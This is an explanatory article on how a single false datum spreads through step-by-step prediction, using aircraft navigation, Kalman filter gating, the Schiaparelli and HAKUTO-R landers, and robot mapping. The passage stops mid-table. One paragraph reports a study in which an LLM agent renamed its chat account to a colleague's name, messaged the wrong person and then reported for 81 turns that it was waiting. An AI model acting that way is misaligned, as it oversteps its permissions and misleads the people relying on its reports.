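# How one false belief spreads through sequential prediction and planning

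## What can happen after a system accepts one false datum

Many computer systems predict and plan one step at a time, starting each step from the result of the last. An aircraft's navigation unit calculates a new position from the previous one, a robot extends its existing map, and a language model (a program that writes text piece by piece) reads its own earlier sentences before adding another. A false datum is a wrong item that such a system accepts as true, such as a sensor reading, a statement, a remembered fact or a training example. Later steps may correct it, carry it along unchanged, or build on it until the system's model of the world is useless. Engineers call the build-up of error compounding error when predictions or actions depend on earlier, imperfect ones.

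On 10 March 2015 the captain of an Airbus A330 leaving Sydney for Kuala Lumpur entered the wrong longitude for the departure gate in the aircraft's navigation system. The gate is at about 151° 9.8′ east, but the flight recorder showed an entry of 15° 19.79′ east, almost the same digits with the degree mark one place too early. That put the aircraft off Cape Town, some 11,000 km away. *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X 9M-XXM* (2016), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, traces how the error spread. The inertial unit measures the aircraft's movement and adds each small change to the last calculated position, so every later position contained the error. The magnetic heading was also wrong, because the system converts true north to magnetic north with a correction that depends on location. The correction for the false position differed from Sydney's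 by about 36 degrees. Soon after take-off the aircraft turned left onto a heading of 132° while the main displays showed 170°, and it crossed the departure path of the parallel runway.

The aircraft had GPS receivers, but its systems were designed to treat the GPS position as invalid if it differed grossly from the inertial position. Before departure, both pilots had compared the route with the paper flight plan, and both reported seeing a display page that listed position accuracy as high. Neither check revealed the wrong longitude. Radar and the standby compass did not depend on the false position, so they gave the controller a correct heading from which to guide the crew. The attempt to repair the system made things worse. The first officer switched off two of the three navigation units, the autopilot disengaged, and the captain flew by hand to Melbourne. Since 2013, Airbus had offered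 an upgrade that rejects a typed position if it disagrees with GPS, but this aircraft had not received it.

### Beliefs, predictions and plans

A belief is whatever a system currently treats as true when it predicts or acts. The word implies nothing about consciousness; the A330's belief about its longitude was a stored number. A prediction is an estimate of what will come next, and a world model is the part of a system that makes such estimates, given the present state and an action. If s(t) is the state at step t and u(t) the action, a world model f gives

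s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t)).

In a rollout, the system feeds the predicted s(t+1) back into f to get s(t+2), and so on, with no observation in between. Planning means choosing actions by their predicted results, often by comparing several rollouts. For example, a robot may have to choose between two corridors to reach its charger. If it has a false belief about which wing of the building it is in, its rollouts for both corridors start from the wrong place, and the resulting plan may suit the other wing instead, even if nothing is wrong with f.

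A trajectory is the full record of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions in one run, unlike a rollout, which is imagined. (An agent here is a system that acts repeatedly to complete a task, now often a language model that can use software tools.) *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trajectory from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The false belief that Alex had received the question never became more extreme, but it made waiting look like the right next action each time, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done.

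### Where a falsehood can sit

How long a falsehood lasts depends a good deal on where it is:

- An incoming observation can be false, as when a sensor glitches or a web page gives the wrong date. If the system discards the reading, the falsehood ends there.
- The running state can contain it. This covers a position estimate, a memory file and a language model's context, meaning the text the model reads before it produces its next output, including its own earlier output. A falsehood in the running state lasts until something overwrites it or the system stops using it.
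- The learned parameters can encode it. These are the numbers that training sets, also called weights. Clearing the context leaves them untouched, so the same falsehood can return in every new run.

A falsehood can move between a system's inputs, running state and weights. The A330's false longitude began as an input and then stayed in the running state for the rest of the flight. If developers later train a model on an agent's mistaken notes, an error in the agent's context can end up in the model's weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) similarly notes that errors in language-model agents can arise in memory, stored skills and protocols as well as in parameters.

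The list leaves out changes to the world outside the system, which matter for agents. The chat account stayed renamed, and Wang and colleagues point out that restoring the agent's earlier state would not have changed the name back. An agent that checked the company directory afterwards would have read its own mistake as a new observation.

### The growth factor

A small piece of arithmetic separates the possible outcomes. Let e(t) be the size of the error at step t, for example the distance in kilometres between a vehicle's estimated position and its true one. Suppose that each step multiplies the error by a fixed number a, the growth factor:

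e(t+1) = a · e(t), and therefore e(t) = aᵗ · e(0).

Suppose a system starts with an error of 1, which is multiplied by a at each step. After ten steps, the error is about 0.001 if a = 0.5, still 1 if a = 1, and about 6.2 if a = 1.2. After ten more steps with a = 1.2, it is about 38. The difference between a = 1 and a = 1.2 is hard to notice over a single step, which is one reason a system can look accurate in short tests and fail in long ones.

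Two processes set the value of a. Prediction alone multiplies the error by some number m. For a position offset in simple dead reckoning m is close to 1, since a vehicle that starts one kilometre off and measures its movements perfectly will stay one kilometre off. For an unstable process, where nearby starting points lead to increasingly different outcomes, m is above 1. Fresh evidence works the other way. If an accurate observation arrives and the system moves its estimate a fraction k of the way towards it, a share 1 − k of the error remains, so

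a = (1 − k) · m.

With m = 1.2 and k = 0.5, the growth factor a is 0.6, and about 0.6% of the original error is left after ten steps. Any k above one sixth would make this error shrink. Inside a rollout there is no evidence, so k is 0 and a equals m.

An error can fade even if evidence doesn't arrive at every step, as long as the per-step factors over a whole stretch multiply to less than 1. If the error grows by a factor of 1.2 at each of ten steps and a check at the tenth then removes 90% of it, about 0.62 times the original error is left, so the error fades as the cycle repeats. If the check removes only 80%, about 1.24 times the original is left and the error keeps growing.

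Reusing a datum many times adds no evidence that it is true. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses the term "history error accumulation" for cases where an early wrong assumption, such as a missing filter in a database query, stays in an agent's working state and later steps treat it as correct. The results can all agree and still be wrong, because they come from the same query. Agents in long tasks also tend to patch the latest output rather than go back to the assumption. In the terms above, k stays at 0 even though the system appears to be correcting itself.

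The Sydney flight shows that k may depend on the size of the error. Many systems reject observations that differ too much from their current estimate, because sensors sometimes fail. Such a rule lets small errors fade but can make a large one permanent. The A330's rule discounted GPS when it would have been most useful.

The recursion is a simplification even when the error is a distance. Real systems track many quantities that affect one another, the value of *a* changes from step to step, and for a learned model one may know only an upper bound on *a*. A belief such as "Alex has received my question" is either true or false, so its error hardly has a size. One can instead count the conclusions that depend on the belief, or ask how likely the system is to drop it.

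Wang and colleagues offer a simple model for the second of these. A run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. They set q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 for illustration, not from measurements. A run then has about a 10% chance of avoiding failure over 100 steps without recovery, and about a 60% chance with r = 0.25. In the same model, a falsehood already in place is removed before it causes failure with probability r / (r + b), which is about 83% with these numbers and zero if nothing ever prompts the system to check.

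### One carried error and many new ones

People often explain long-run failure by multiplying the chances of success at each step. If a task has N necessary steps and a system gets each one right with independent probability p, the chance of a perfect run is pᴺ. At p = 0.99, this falls below one half at 69 steps. The formula is a useful baseline, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and can't be repaired, so it doesn't model how one false belief causes later errors.

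Adding a new error w at each step lets the recursion describe both processes: e(t+1) = a · e(t) + w. The table compares a run with a single initial error of 1 to a run that starts with no error and gains a new error of 0.1 at every step, always in the same direction.

| Growth factor a | One initial error of 1, after ten steps | 0.1 added at each step, after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
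| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 2.6 |

The middle row is where the confusion comes from. Both runs end with an error of 1, and nobody could tell them apart from the final state. The remedies differ, however. Correcting one datum at the start would have saved the first run completely, while the second needs more accurate steps or regular correction throughout. In the top row the single error has practically vanished, but the new ones keep the total near 0.2 for as long as they arrive. (If the new errors pointed in random directions they would partly cancel, and the second column would be smaller.)

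Real runs usually mix inherited errors with new ones. The A330's crew carried one false longitude, then made a new mistake with the switches while trying to deal with its effects. Separating the two kinds of error requires reading the trajectory, as some recent work on agents does. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 68 data-analysis tasks with 2,225 turns in total, where later requests depended on earlier filters, definitions and results. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Later turns may simply be harder, so the drop alone doesn't show that early errors spread. But they also classified the wrong answers, using "cascade error" for a turn that was correct in itself but relied on a wrong earlier result. Cascade errors were the largest group of failures specific to long tasks. Those failures, which also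 include picking the wrong earlier state and forgetting relevant history, made up 52% to 69% of all failures, depending on the model. An AI coding agent assigned the labels, and a human audit found good though imperfect agreement.

Xu and colleagues also cleared the agents' code environment once partway through each task. If stored falsehoods were causing later errors, clearing them should improve scores. Clearing helped slightly in tasks where the agent would otherwise have scored low or middling on the remaining turns. It hurt substantially where the agent would have scored high, presumably because it also deleted correct results. Some of this could be chance, since runs selected for a low score tend to do better on a second attempt regardless of what is changed. The experiment is therefore consistent with a carried error but does not prove it.

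*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compares the first mistakes in 1,122 agent runs with all 6,967 mistakes, roughly six per run. Reasoning and planning account for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions account for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. This suggests that many bad actions result from an earlier bad judgment, so a count of mistakes would exaggerate the number of separate causes. However, these are shares across runs, based on language models' judgments, and they do not establish that any particular action followed from any particular belief.

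### Fault, error and failure

Engineers in dependable computing, which concerns systems that people can justifiably trust, have long used separate words for the cause (a fault), the wrong state (an error) and the visible result (a failure). *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error.

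At Sydney, the captain's mistyped entry was the fault, the resulting wrong longitude in the inertial unit was the error, and the unit failed when it sent a wrong heading to the rest of the aircraft. Ground engineers later swapped the navigation units, restarted the flight management system and found nothing broken, so a false datum can cause a failure even when the equipment is working properly.

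Errors do not always become failures. Avižienis and colleagues note that the system may never use the wrong part of its state, that a later value may overwrite it, or that redundancy, deliberate or accidental, may stop it from having any effect. They call an error latent while it is present and undetected. An error spreads when one component's failure becomes an external fault for any component that relies on it, which can cause a new error and then a new failure there. The inertial unit, for example, output the wrong heading, and the flight guidance system took it as input. Because each step looks like the cause of the next, investigators can disagree about which one was "the" error in a long run.

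A false belief is often compared to corrupted data. In this comparison, one damaged item corrupts everything computed from it, and restoring the correct item repairs the system. The claim about repair needs testing, because the system may keep conclusions it has already drawn from the damaged item.

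## One wrong sensor reading: a tracking filter and the Schiaparelli Mars lander

That claim is simple to test on a tracking filter, the part of a navigation system that estimates position from noisy sensors. Its beliefs are numbers, so one can follow a false reading through it by hand. The best-known kind is the Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán. NASA flew a version of it on the Apollo missions. NASA's technical bulletin *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) reports that the agency later flew well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions and many robotic ones without attributing a failure to such a filter.

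### Predicting and correcting

Imagine a trolley on a straight track. The filter stores an estimate x of the trolley's position in metres and a variance P, which is the expected squared error in that estimate. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of the error in metres.

In the predict step, the filter applies its model of how the trolley moves. This one assumes that the trolley stays put except for a random drift with a variance of 1 per step, the process variance. The estimate therefore stays the same and P rises by 1. In the update step, a sensor reading z arrives. Its random error has a variance R of 2, the measurement variance. The filter weighs the two uncertainties against each other and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading:

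K = P / (P + R)

new x = x + K · (z − x)

new P = (1 − K) · P

The innovation is the difference z − x between the reading and the prediction. The gain K is the fraction called k in the growth-factor arithmetic. With these settings, K settles at 0.5. If P is 1 after an update, the next prediction raises P to 2, K is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, and the update brings P back to 1.

The formulas for K and P don't include the reading z, so even a wildly wrong reading doesn't change the filter's stated uncertainty. That uncertainty is the error to expect if the filter's assumptions hold.

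Suppose the trolley and the estimate are both at 0, and every reading is exact except one, which is wrong by 100. The filter moves its estimate by half of that, to 50, while P still indicates a typical error of 1. Each correct reading then halves the error, so the growth factor is 0.5. The estimate falls to 25, then to 12.5, and after ten correct readings it is about 0.05.

Later evidence outweighed the false reading, so nobody had to find and correct it, whereas corrupted data is usually thought to need such a repair. The filter keeps no record of past readings, so it couldn't have gone back to this one, though methods that estimate a whole history at once can. The error still mattered while it lasted, because a controller that used the estimate in the first step or two would have been acting on a position tens of metres off.

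### A gate against outliers

To keep out readings like that, engineers often add a gate, which rejects any reading whose innovation is too large, much as the A330's systems rejected its GPS position. In the example, the innovation should have a variance of P + R = 4, or a standard deviation of 2 metres. A gate at three standard deviations accepts anything within 6 metres of the prediction. The false reading is 100 metres away, or fifty standard deviations, so the filter discards it and the estimate stays at 0.

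Rejecting a reading does little harm when the filter is working well. Without an update, P doesn't shrink, so it is still 3 when the next reading arrives. The gate is then slightly wider, at about 6.7 metres, and the filter gives that reading a little more weight than usual. If the noise is normally distributed, the gate will also reject about one good reading in 370.

To get a single number to compare with the limit, a system that tracks several quantities at once squares the innovations and scales them by their expected variances and correlations. The result is the squared Mahalanobis distance. *FusionCore* (2026), which describes navigation software for robots, gives an example in which a GPS position jumps by 500 metres. The limit is 16.27, which only one good reading in a thousand should exceed. The squared distance is 60,505, so the software leaves its estimate unchanged.

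In *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, the second edition of the handbook that the bulletin introduces, Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) argue that a purely linear filter doesn't need this kind of editing. But spacecraft mostly use the extended Kalman filter, which replaces curved relationships with straight-line approximations that are accurate only for small corrections. Carpenter and D'Souza consider a gate essential for this filter, because a large innovation would make the approximation inaccurate even if the sensor were working as specified.

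### When the gate rejects true readings

If the same false reading arrives just before the gate becomes active, the estimate is then 50 and P is 1, while the trolley is still at 0. The next reading is correct, but it is 50 metres from the prediction and the gate extends only 6 metres on either side, so the filter rejects that reading and the one after it.

Only the growth of P can end this. Each prediction adds 1 and no update takes anything away, so when the nth correct reading arrives, P is 1 + n and the innovation should have a variance of n + 3. The gate accepts the reading once

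3 · √(n + 3) ≥ 50, which means n ≥ 274.8.

The estimate therefore stays wrong for about 275 steps, with no visible improvement. When the filter accepts the 275th reading, P has reached 276 and the gain is 276/278, or 0.993, so the filter removes almost all of the error in one step and ends up 0.36 metres from the truth.

The wait depends heavily on the size of the falsehood:

| Error in the false reading | Error it leaves in the estimate | First true reading the gate accepts |
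|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1st |
| 20 | 10 | 9th |
| 50 | 25 | 67th |
| 100 | 50 | 275th |
| 200 | 100 | 1,109th |

Because the gate widens with the square root of time, doubling a large error roughly quadruples the wait. Without a gate, ten correct readings would have removed 99.9% of any error in the table. With realistic noise the wait varies, and more often than not it will be shorter than the table's figure, because the trolley may drift into range. If the designer had set the process variance to zero, P would never grow after the error entered, and the gate would reject the true position for ever.

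This is a case of filter divergence, in which the estimate is far from the truth but the filter's stated uncertainty stays small. Late readings can also cause divergence, for example when a camera image takes time to process. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that a gate may reject such readings even though they are accurate, and that a filter that keeps treating them as current can build up enough error to diverge.

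Tuning can make a gate stricter than intended. Engineers often set the measurement variance by checking whether innovations are as large as the filter predicts. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that this goes wrong if they count only accepted readings, because the gate has already removed the largest innovations. The sensor then looks more precise than it is, the software lowers its noise setting, and the gate narrows and rejects more good readings. The bias is small at first. By the paper's formula, a three-standard-deviation gate in one dimension reduces the variance of accepted innovations to about 97% of its true value. But the bias appears even when every other assumption of the filter is correct. In the paper's simulated tracking runs, uncorrected tuning produced the wrong noise level, while a corrected version stayed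 close to the true one.

A failure much like the worked example occurred above the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japan time. ispace (2023), a Japanese company, reported that its HAKUTO-R lander was approaching its landing site when it passed over a crater rim, a cliff about 3 km high. The measured altitude correctly rose sharply. Because it now differed so much from the estimated altitude, the software classed the sensor as faulty and rejected its readings from then on. When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander had slowed to under 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

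No sensor had failed. SpaceNews reported that Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company had deliberately included the rule to protect the lander against a hardware fault. ispace had moved the landing site after the main design review in 2021, and its simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new approach. The error therefore began in the software's assumptions about the terrain, and the gate then rejected the sensor readings that could have corrected it.

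### Letting the evidence back in

NASA's bulletin recommends several remedies, including letting operators override the outlier test. Carpenter and D'Souza describe a three-way switch for each type of measurement, which can accept a reading if it passes the gate, inhibit it regardless, or force it in regardless. In the trolley example, each true reading the operators force in halves the error, and after four of them the gate accepts the fifth unaided.

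Operators should also be able to reset the variance with a single command, without changing the estimate. If they set P to 1,000 before the next update, the gate widens to about 95 metres on either side, the filter accepts the true reading, and the remaining error is 0.1 metres. This avoids a wait of 275 steps.

The bulletin's other safeguard is a backup trajectory from which the filter can restart. Measurements never alter this trajectory, so a false reading cannot affect it. The backup would not have helped the A330 at Sydney, because the false longitude was the starting point.

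A gentler gate could make some of these interventions unnecessary. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) describes one for camera measurements. The filter keeps readings that lie outside the limit, but assigns more noise to a reading the further out it lies. With the trolley's numbers and a limit of three standard deviations, the original false reading would move the estimate by about 0.4 metres instead of 50. If the estimate were already wrong by 50 metres, true readings would bring the error below 1 metre in thirteen steps.

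The gentler gate gives weaker protection against a persistent sensor error. Suppose the estimate is right and the sensor reads 50 metres too high at every step. The innovations are the same size as before, so the gentler gate would move the correct estimate almost all the way to the false value in the same thirteen steps. The strict gate would reject the readings for 275 steps and then accept them too. A long run of rejections shows that something is wrong, since ten in a row would be almost impossible if the filter and sensor both worked as modelled, but the innovations don't show which of the two is at fault. To find out, the system needs other evidence, such as another instrument or a fact about the world that rules one of them out.

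### Schiaparelli's descent

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander had such evidence on board, but its software did not use it. ESA built the lander to demonstrate entry, descent and landing before a larger mission. *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (2018) describes how the guidance computer itself triggered the main events of the descent, from opening the parachute to cutting off the thrusters. The times below come from Tolker-Nielsen's *EXOMARS 2016* (2017), the published summary of the official inquiry. The altitudes at which the parachute opened and the heat shield was released come from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016).

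| Time on 19 October 2016 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:42:07 | Schiaparelli enters the atmosphere |
| 14:45:23 | The computer triggers the parachute, at an altitude of 12 km |
| Within seconds | The rotation sensor saturates and the attitude estimate goes wrong |
| 14:46:03 | The front heat shield separates, at 7.8 km |
| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The computer adopts the radar's ranges after a failed consistency check |
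| 14:46:49 | The back shell and parachute separate |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters fire |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, at about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s |
| 14:48:05 | Planned landing time |

The trouble began with the inertial measurement unit, which measured how fast the lander was rotating. The computer added up those rates to obtain the attitude, the direction the lander was pointing. A Sun sensor had supplied the starting value before entry. After that, the software had no routine for correcting the attitude from other evidence, so an error in it would persist without shrinking, as the error in the A330's longitude did.

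As the parachute filled, it swung the lander faster than the unit could measure, and the unit flagged its output as saturated. While the flag was up, the software assumed the lander was rotating at the maximum measurable rate and kept adding that rotation to its attitude estimate, although the lander was swinging back and forth. This lasted about one second, according to ESA. By the end, the estimated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were hanging almost upside down. The swinging soon died down, and Schiaparelli hung under its parachute with oscillations of less than three degrees.

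The false reading was actually the same false rate repeated for a second. The engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. At the same pace, the error would have reached only two or three degrees in that time, and Tolker-Nielsen judges that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

For nearly a minute the false attitude did no harm, because the next event, the release of the heat shield, ran on a timer. In the vocabulary of dependable computing, the error was latent. Then the radar came on. It worked correctly and measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. To turn that distance into an altitude, the computer had to allow for the lander's tilt:

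altitude = distance · cos(tilt)

With no tilt, a distance of 4 km means an altitude of 4 km. With a tilt of 165 degrees, the cosine is about −0.97, so the same distance gives an altitude of −3.9 km, which is underground. The trolley's filter recovered because each reading measured the position directly. Schiaparelli's computer used its false tilt estimate to convert each distance reading into an altitude, so even correct readings gave false altitudes.

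The software compared the changes in velocity and altitude from the radar with those from the inertial unit, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. The designers had planned for such a failure only as a sign of radar trouble, so the software never checked whether the attitude estimate was wrong. Because the lander could not land without its radar, they had the software use the radar ranges anyway once a time limit passed.

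Within seconds, the computer released the back shell and parachute because the computed altitude was below the limit for doing so. It then started the thrusters, which it was meant to switch off when the lander's estimated energy, based on speed and altitude, fell below a set value. In Martian gravity, an altitude of −3.7 km, for example, contributes about −13,700 joules per kilogram, which would cancel the kinetic energy of any speed up to about 165 m/s. The switch-off condition was therefore met from the start. The thrusters ran for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and the computer started the surface systems while the lander was in free fall.

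### A wrong estimate and an irreversible action

Schiaparelli released its parachute about 85 seconds after the sensor saturated. A correction within that time would have left the rest of the descent plan intact. After that, the filter could still have corrected its estimate, even perfectly, but the lander could not reattach its parachute and would have had to rely on its thrusters alone.

Whether an error lasts too long therefore depends on how soon the system next takes an action it cannot undo. The trolley's 275 steps would be harmless if nothing used the estimate in the meantime. Even the ungated filter, which halves its error at every step, would be too slow if a controller acted on the first bad estimate.

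Thresholds worsened the effects of the error on Schiaparelli. The computer moved to a new phase of the descent as soon as the estimated altitude fell below a set number, so an impossibly low estimate triggered the change just as a slightly low one would. A rule that also checked whether the altitude was possible would have treated the two differently.

### The missing checks

Tolker-Nielsen points out that the false attitude was impossible on the evidence the lander already had. The radar was receiving echoes from the surface, which it could not have done while pointing at the sky. The inquiry made sixteen recommendations, and one of them lists checks for the software to run in flight:

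- Check whether the attitude is plausible.
- Check the sign of the altitude, which cannot be negative.
- Check that the downward acceleration in the last phase does not exceed gravity.
- Check the size of any change in altitude, since a lander cannot go from 3.7 km to below ground in one second.
- Compare the measurements with the altitudes and accelerations expected at each time before the flight.

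These tests take little computation, and any of several would have raised an alarm. But an alarm alone would not have been enough. The existing comparison between the radar and the inertial unit had raised one, and the software continued because its designers had given it no better option. The inquiry therefore also asked for back-up modes that attempt a landing under degraded conditions. It suggested that the computer could have used the radar to find the direction of the vertical and correct the false attitude. Tolker-Nielsen writes that the equipment on board could potentially have achieved a landing even after the saturation, though this is an engineering judgment that nobody has tested in flight.

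The account of what went wrong is better supported. The lander sent data throughout its descent, and ESA reproduced its behaviour in computer simulations of the control system. To check whether the inertial unit had broken, the investigators tested it under similar accelerations and calculated the rotation independently from the accelerometers. Both results indicated that the fast rotation was real.

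Schiaparelli's software contained no machine learning. Engineers wrote its model of the descent by hand, including the rule for a saturated sensor and the energy formula. Apart from a sign error that proved harmless in tests, the software did what its specification required. So a false value can spread from one step to the next, and into action, even in software without the peculiarities of trained systems.

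The hand-built simulations that engineers used to test the descent also contained an error. Their parachute model left out the way a canopy's area pulses at supersonic speed, so they predicted a much calmer opening than the real one. The team ran many simulations with random variations (Monte Carlo analysis), but all of them used the same parachute model. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory repeated the analysis with a more detailed model, many runs exceeded the sensor's range.

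Several recommendations therefore concern work on the ground. The inquiry asked the engineers to analyse worst cases deliberately as well as sampling likely ones. It also asked suppliers to validate the mathematical models of their equipment, because after the inertial unit was delivered, nobody had tested how it behaved in saturation. For the next mission, it suggested that the software might ignore the inertial unit during parachute deployment.

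### A sensor that stays wrong

Schiaparelli's inertial unit gave false readings for about a second and then worked normally. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, a faulty sensor kept giving readings that were much too high for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An automatic system called MCAS, which used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, treated the high reading as a sign that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down. When the pilots pulled it back up, MCAS pushed it down again.

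Without a gate, a sensor that read 100 metres too high at every step would pull the trolley's estimate 100 metres too high and keep it there. Resetting the estimate to the true position would help only until the next reading, which would push it 50 metres too high. On the 737 MAX, the fix had to address the source of the error. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors, keeps MCAS from acting if they disagree, and limits how often MCAS can push the nose down.

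## One false match in a robot's map

The trolley's filter kept only its latest position. A robot that maps a building also keeps estimates of everywhere it has been, so one false piece of data can corrupt earlier estimates that were correct. The robot has to build the map and find its place on it at the same time, a task known as simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Robot vacuum cleaners and warehouse vehicles use SLAM. *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models* (Lajoie, Hu and colleagues, 2018) argues that false matches between places are the main cause of SLAM failures.

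### Poses, odometry and loop closures

A pose is the robot's position and the direction it faces at one moment. Odometry measures the movement from each pose to the next, for example by counting wheel turns or comparing successive camera images. Every measurement is slightly off, and the errors add up. After a long drive, the map may show one corridor as two.

A loop closure is a claim that the robot has returned to a place it already knows. Software compares the current camera image or laser scan with stored ones and, if it finds a match, calculates how far apart the two poses are. The system then uses that estimate to correct the whole map, as the survey *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025) describes. Suppose a robot drives five metres out and five metres back, but its odometry measures each outward metre as 1.1 metres. When the robot returns, the map places it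 half a metre from its starting point. A correct loop closure reduces that error to about five centimetres, by the method explained below.

Two places can look the same to a sensor, which roboticists call perceptual aliasing. If a building has two similar corridors, a robot in the second may match what it sees to its stored images of the first. *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) gives an example from a field test on flat, Mars-like ground. Two laser scans taken 17.28 metres apart had a similarity score of 0.757 and 381 matching points. The default settings required a score of 0.7 and 80 matching points, so they would have accepted this false match. Stricter settings also removed many true matches, and some pairs with over 300 matching points were still wrong.

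*3D Foundation Model-Based Loop Closing for Decentralized Collaborative SLAM* (2026) reports that real matches are harder to tell from false ones with recent learned matchers, because these confidently pair images from almost any viewpoint. On the Topo-Bench benchmark, *Change-Robust Online Topological Memory for Long-Term Relocalization and Semantic Navigation* (2026) found that every method it tested had low accuracy when a look-alike competed with the true place.

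### How one false closure shrinks a map

Suppose a robot drives ten steps of 1 metre down a straight corridor and its odometry is exact. The map puts the start at 0 and the end at 10. But the two ends of the corridor look alike, and the matching software wrongly matches the end to the start. The map now has ten true constraints from odometry and one false loop closure, and it cannot satisfy all eleven.

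Least squares is the usual way to settle such a conflict. The residual of a constraint is the difference between the measured distance and the distance on the map, and the optimiser chooses the map with the smallest sum of squared residuals. If all constraints have equal weight, every step gets the same length d, and the sum is

cost = 10 · (d − 1)² + (10 · d)²

The first term comes from the odometry, and the second comes from the closure, which puts the total length at 0. The cost is lowest when d is 1/11, or about 0.09, so this one false closure shrinks the map from 10 metres to 0.91 and makes every pose except the first wrong.

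The optimiser has spread the 10-metre discrepancy evenly, leaving a residual of 0.91 metres on each of the eleven constraints. It does this because it minimises the sum of squared residuals, which would be 100 for a single residual of 10 but is about 9.1 for eleven of 0.91. The spreading also hides the false closure, which fits the finished map exactly as well as each true measurement does.

More driving doesn't repair the map. After another ten exact steps, the map puts the robot at 10.91 instead of 20, so the error at the robot's position persists with a growth factor of 1. Correct closures help, but slowly. One correct sighting of the start from the ten-metre mark would stretch the shrunken part to 5.2 metres, and it would take ten of them to reach 9.1. (Real software gives more weight to more accurate measurements. Odometry is usually accurate over a single step, so a real map would often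 shrink less than this one.)

### Switching a closure off

*Switchable Constraints for Robust Pose Graph SLAM* (Sünderhauf and Protzel, 2012) gives each loop closure a switch that controls whether it is used. The optimiser sets the switches at the same time as the poses. In the simplest form, a switch is either on or off, and turning it off adds a fixed penalty to the total that the optimiser minimises.

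If the penalty for switching off a closure is 1, keeping the false closure gives an objective value of about 9.1, as before, while switching it off gives 1, because the odometry then fits perfectly. The optimiser therefore drops the closure, and the map returns to 10 metres. As *AEROS* (2021) explains, the penalty is necessary because the optimiser would otherwise reach the lowest value by switching off every closure, including the true ones.

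The penalty also determines which false closures stay in the map. In this example, keeping a closure that is wrong by D metres adds D²/11 to the total error, which is less than the penalty of 1 if D is below about 3.3. A closure that put the end 3 metres too close to the start would therefore stay, and the map would be 7.3 metres long.

Sünderhauf and Protzel's own switches can take any value between 0 and 1, which suits optimisers that improve a solution in small steps. The optimiser multiplies the closure's residual by the switch value s and adds a penalty of (1 − s)². In the example, s settles at about 0.01 and the map ends at 9.99 metres. Lajoie and colleagues show that the on-off version is equivalent to truncated least squares, in which the penalty for a residual grows with its square up to a limit and then stays constant. A closure whose residual is beyond that limit therefore no longer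 influences the map.

An older remedy, the Huber loss, makes the penalty for large residuals grow in proportion to their size instead of their square. The residuals here are 0.91, below its usual threshold of 1, so the penalty would still grow with their square and the map would still be 0.91 metres long.

### Tests with many false closures

Sünderhauf and Protzel tested their switches by adding up to 1,000 false closures to standard, mostly simulated datasets. The Intel dataset, which a real robot recorded, has only 894 true closures, so the false ones could outnumber them. Even so, the average error between poses stayed within 0.212 to 0.215 metres. They measured the error against the map built from the clean data, since nobody had surveyed the true path.

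Only 2 of the 2,500 runs on these datasets failed, and in both the optimiser had left a single false closure on. In one run, it switched off 749 of the 750 false closures, and the remaining one raised the error to about 6 metres, from a typical 0.0009. Small areas of the map were still accurate, but the overall shape was badly distorted. Combining the switches with the Huber loss fixed both runs.

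An optimiser that starts from a poor guess can still settle on a bad map. *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* (2019) addresses this with a method called GNC, which starts with an easier problem in which every closure has full weight. It solves for the map, lowers the weight of closures that fit badly, and repeats with a stricter limit. On the Intel data, errors hardly changed until more than 40% of closures were false, and they remained acceptable up to 70% or 80%. On the CSAIL data, GNC tolerated 90% false closures. But GNC can take seconds where an ordinary optimiser takes milliseconds, so *Robust Incremental Smoothing and Mapping (riSAM)* (McGann, Rogers and Kaess, 2022) introduced a version fast enough to run as the robot moves.

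### False closures that agree

The GNC tests used random false closures, each of which pulls the map in a different direction. Real false closures often agree with one another. Sünderhauf and Protzel point out that a robot driving down a corridor that looks like another may get a false match from each of several successive images, all with the same offset.

Suppose several closures in the ten-step example all place the robot's end point at its starting point. The optimiser can keep them and shrink the map, or switch them off, which adds a penalty of 1 for each.

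| Agreeing false closures | Cost of keeping all of them | Cost of dropping all of them |
|---|---|---|
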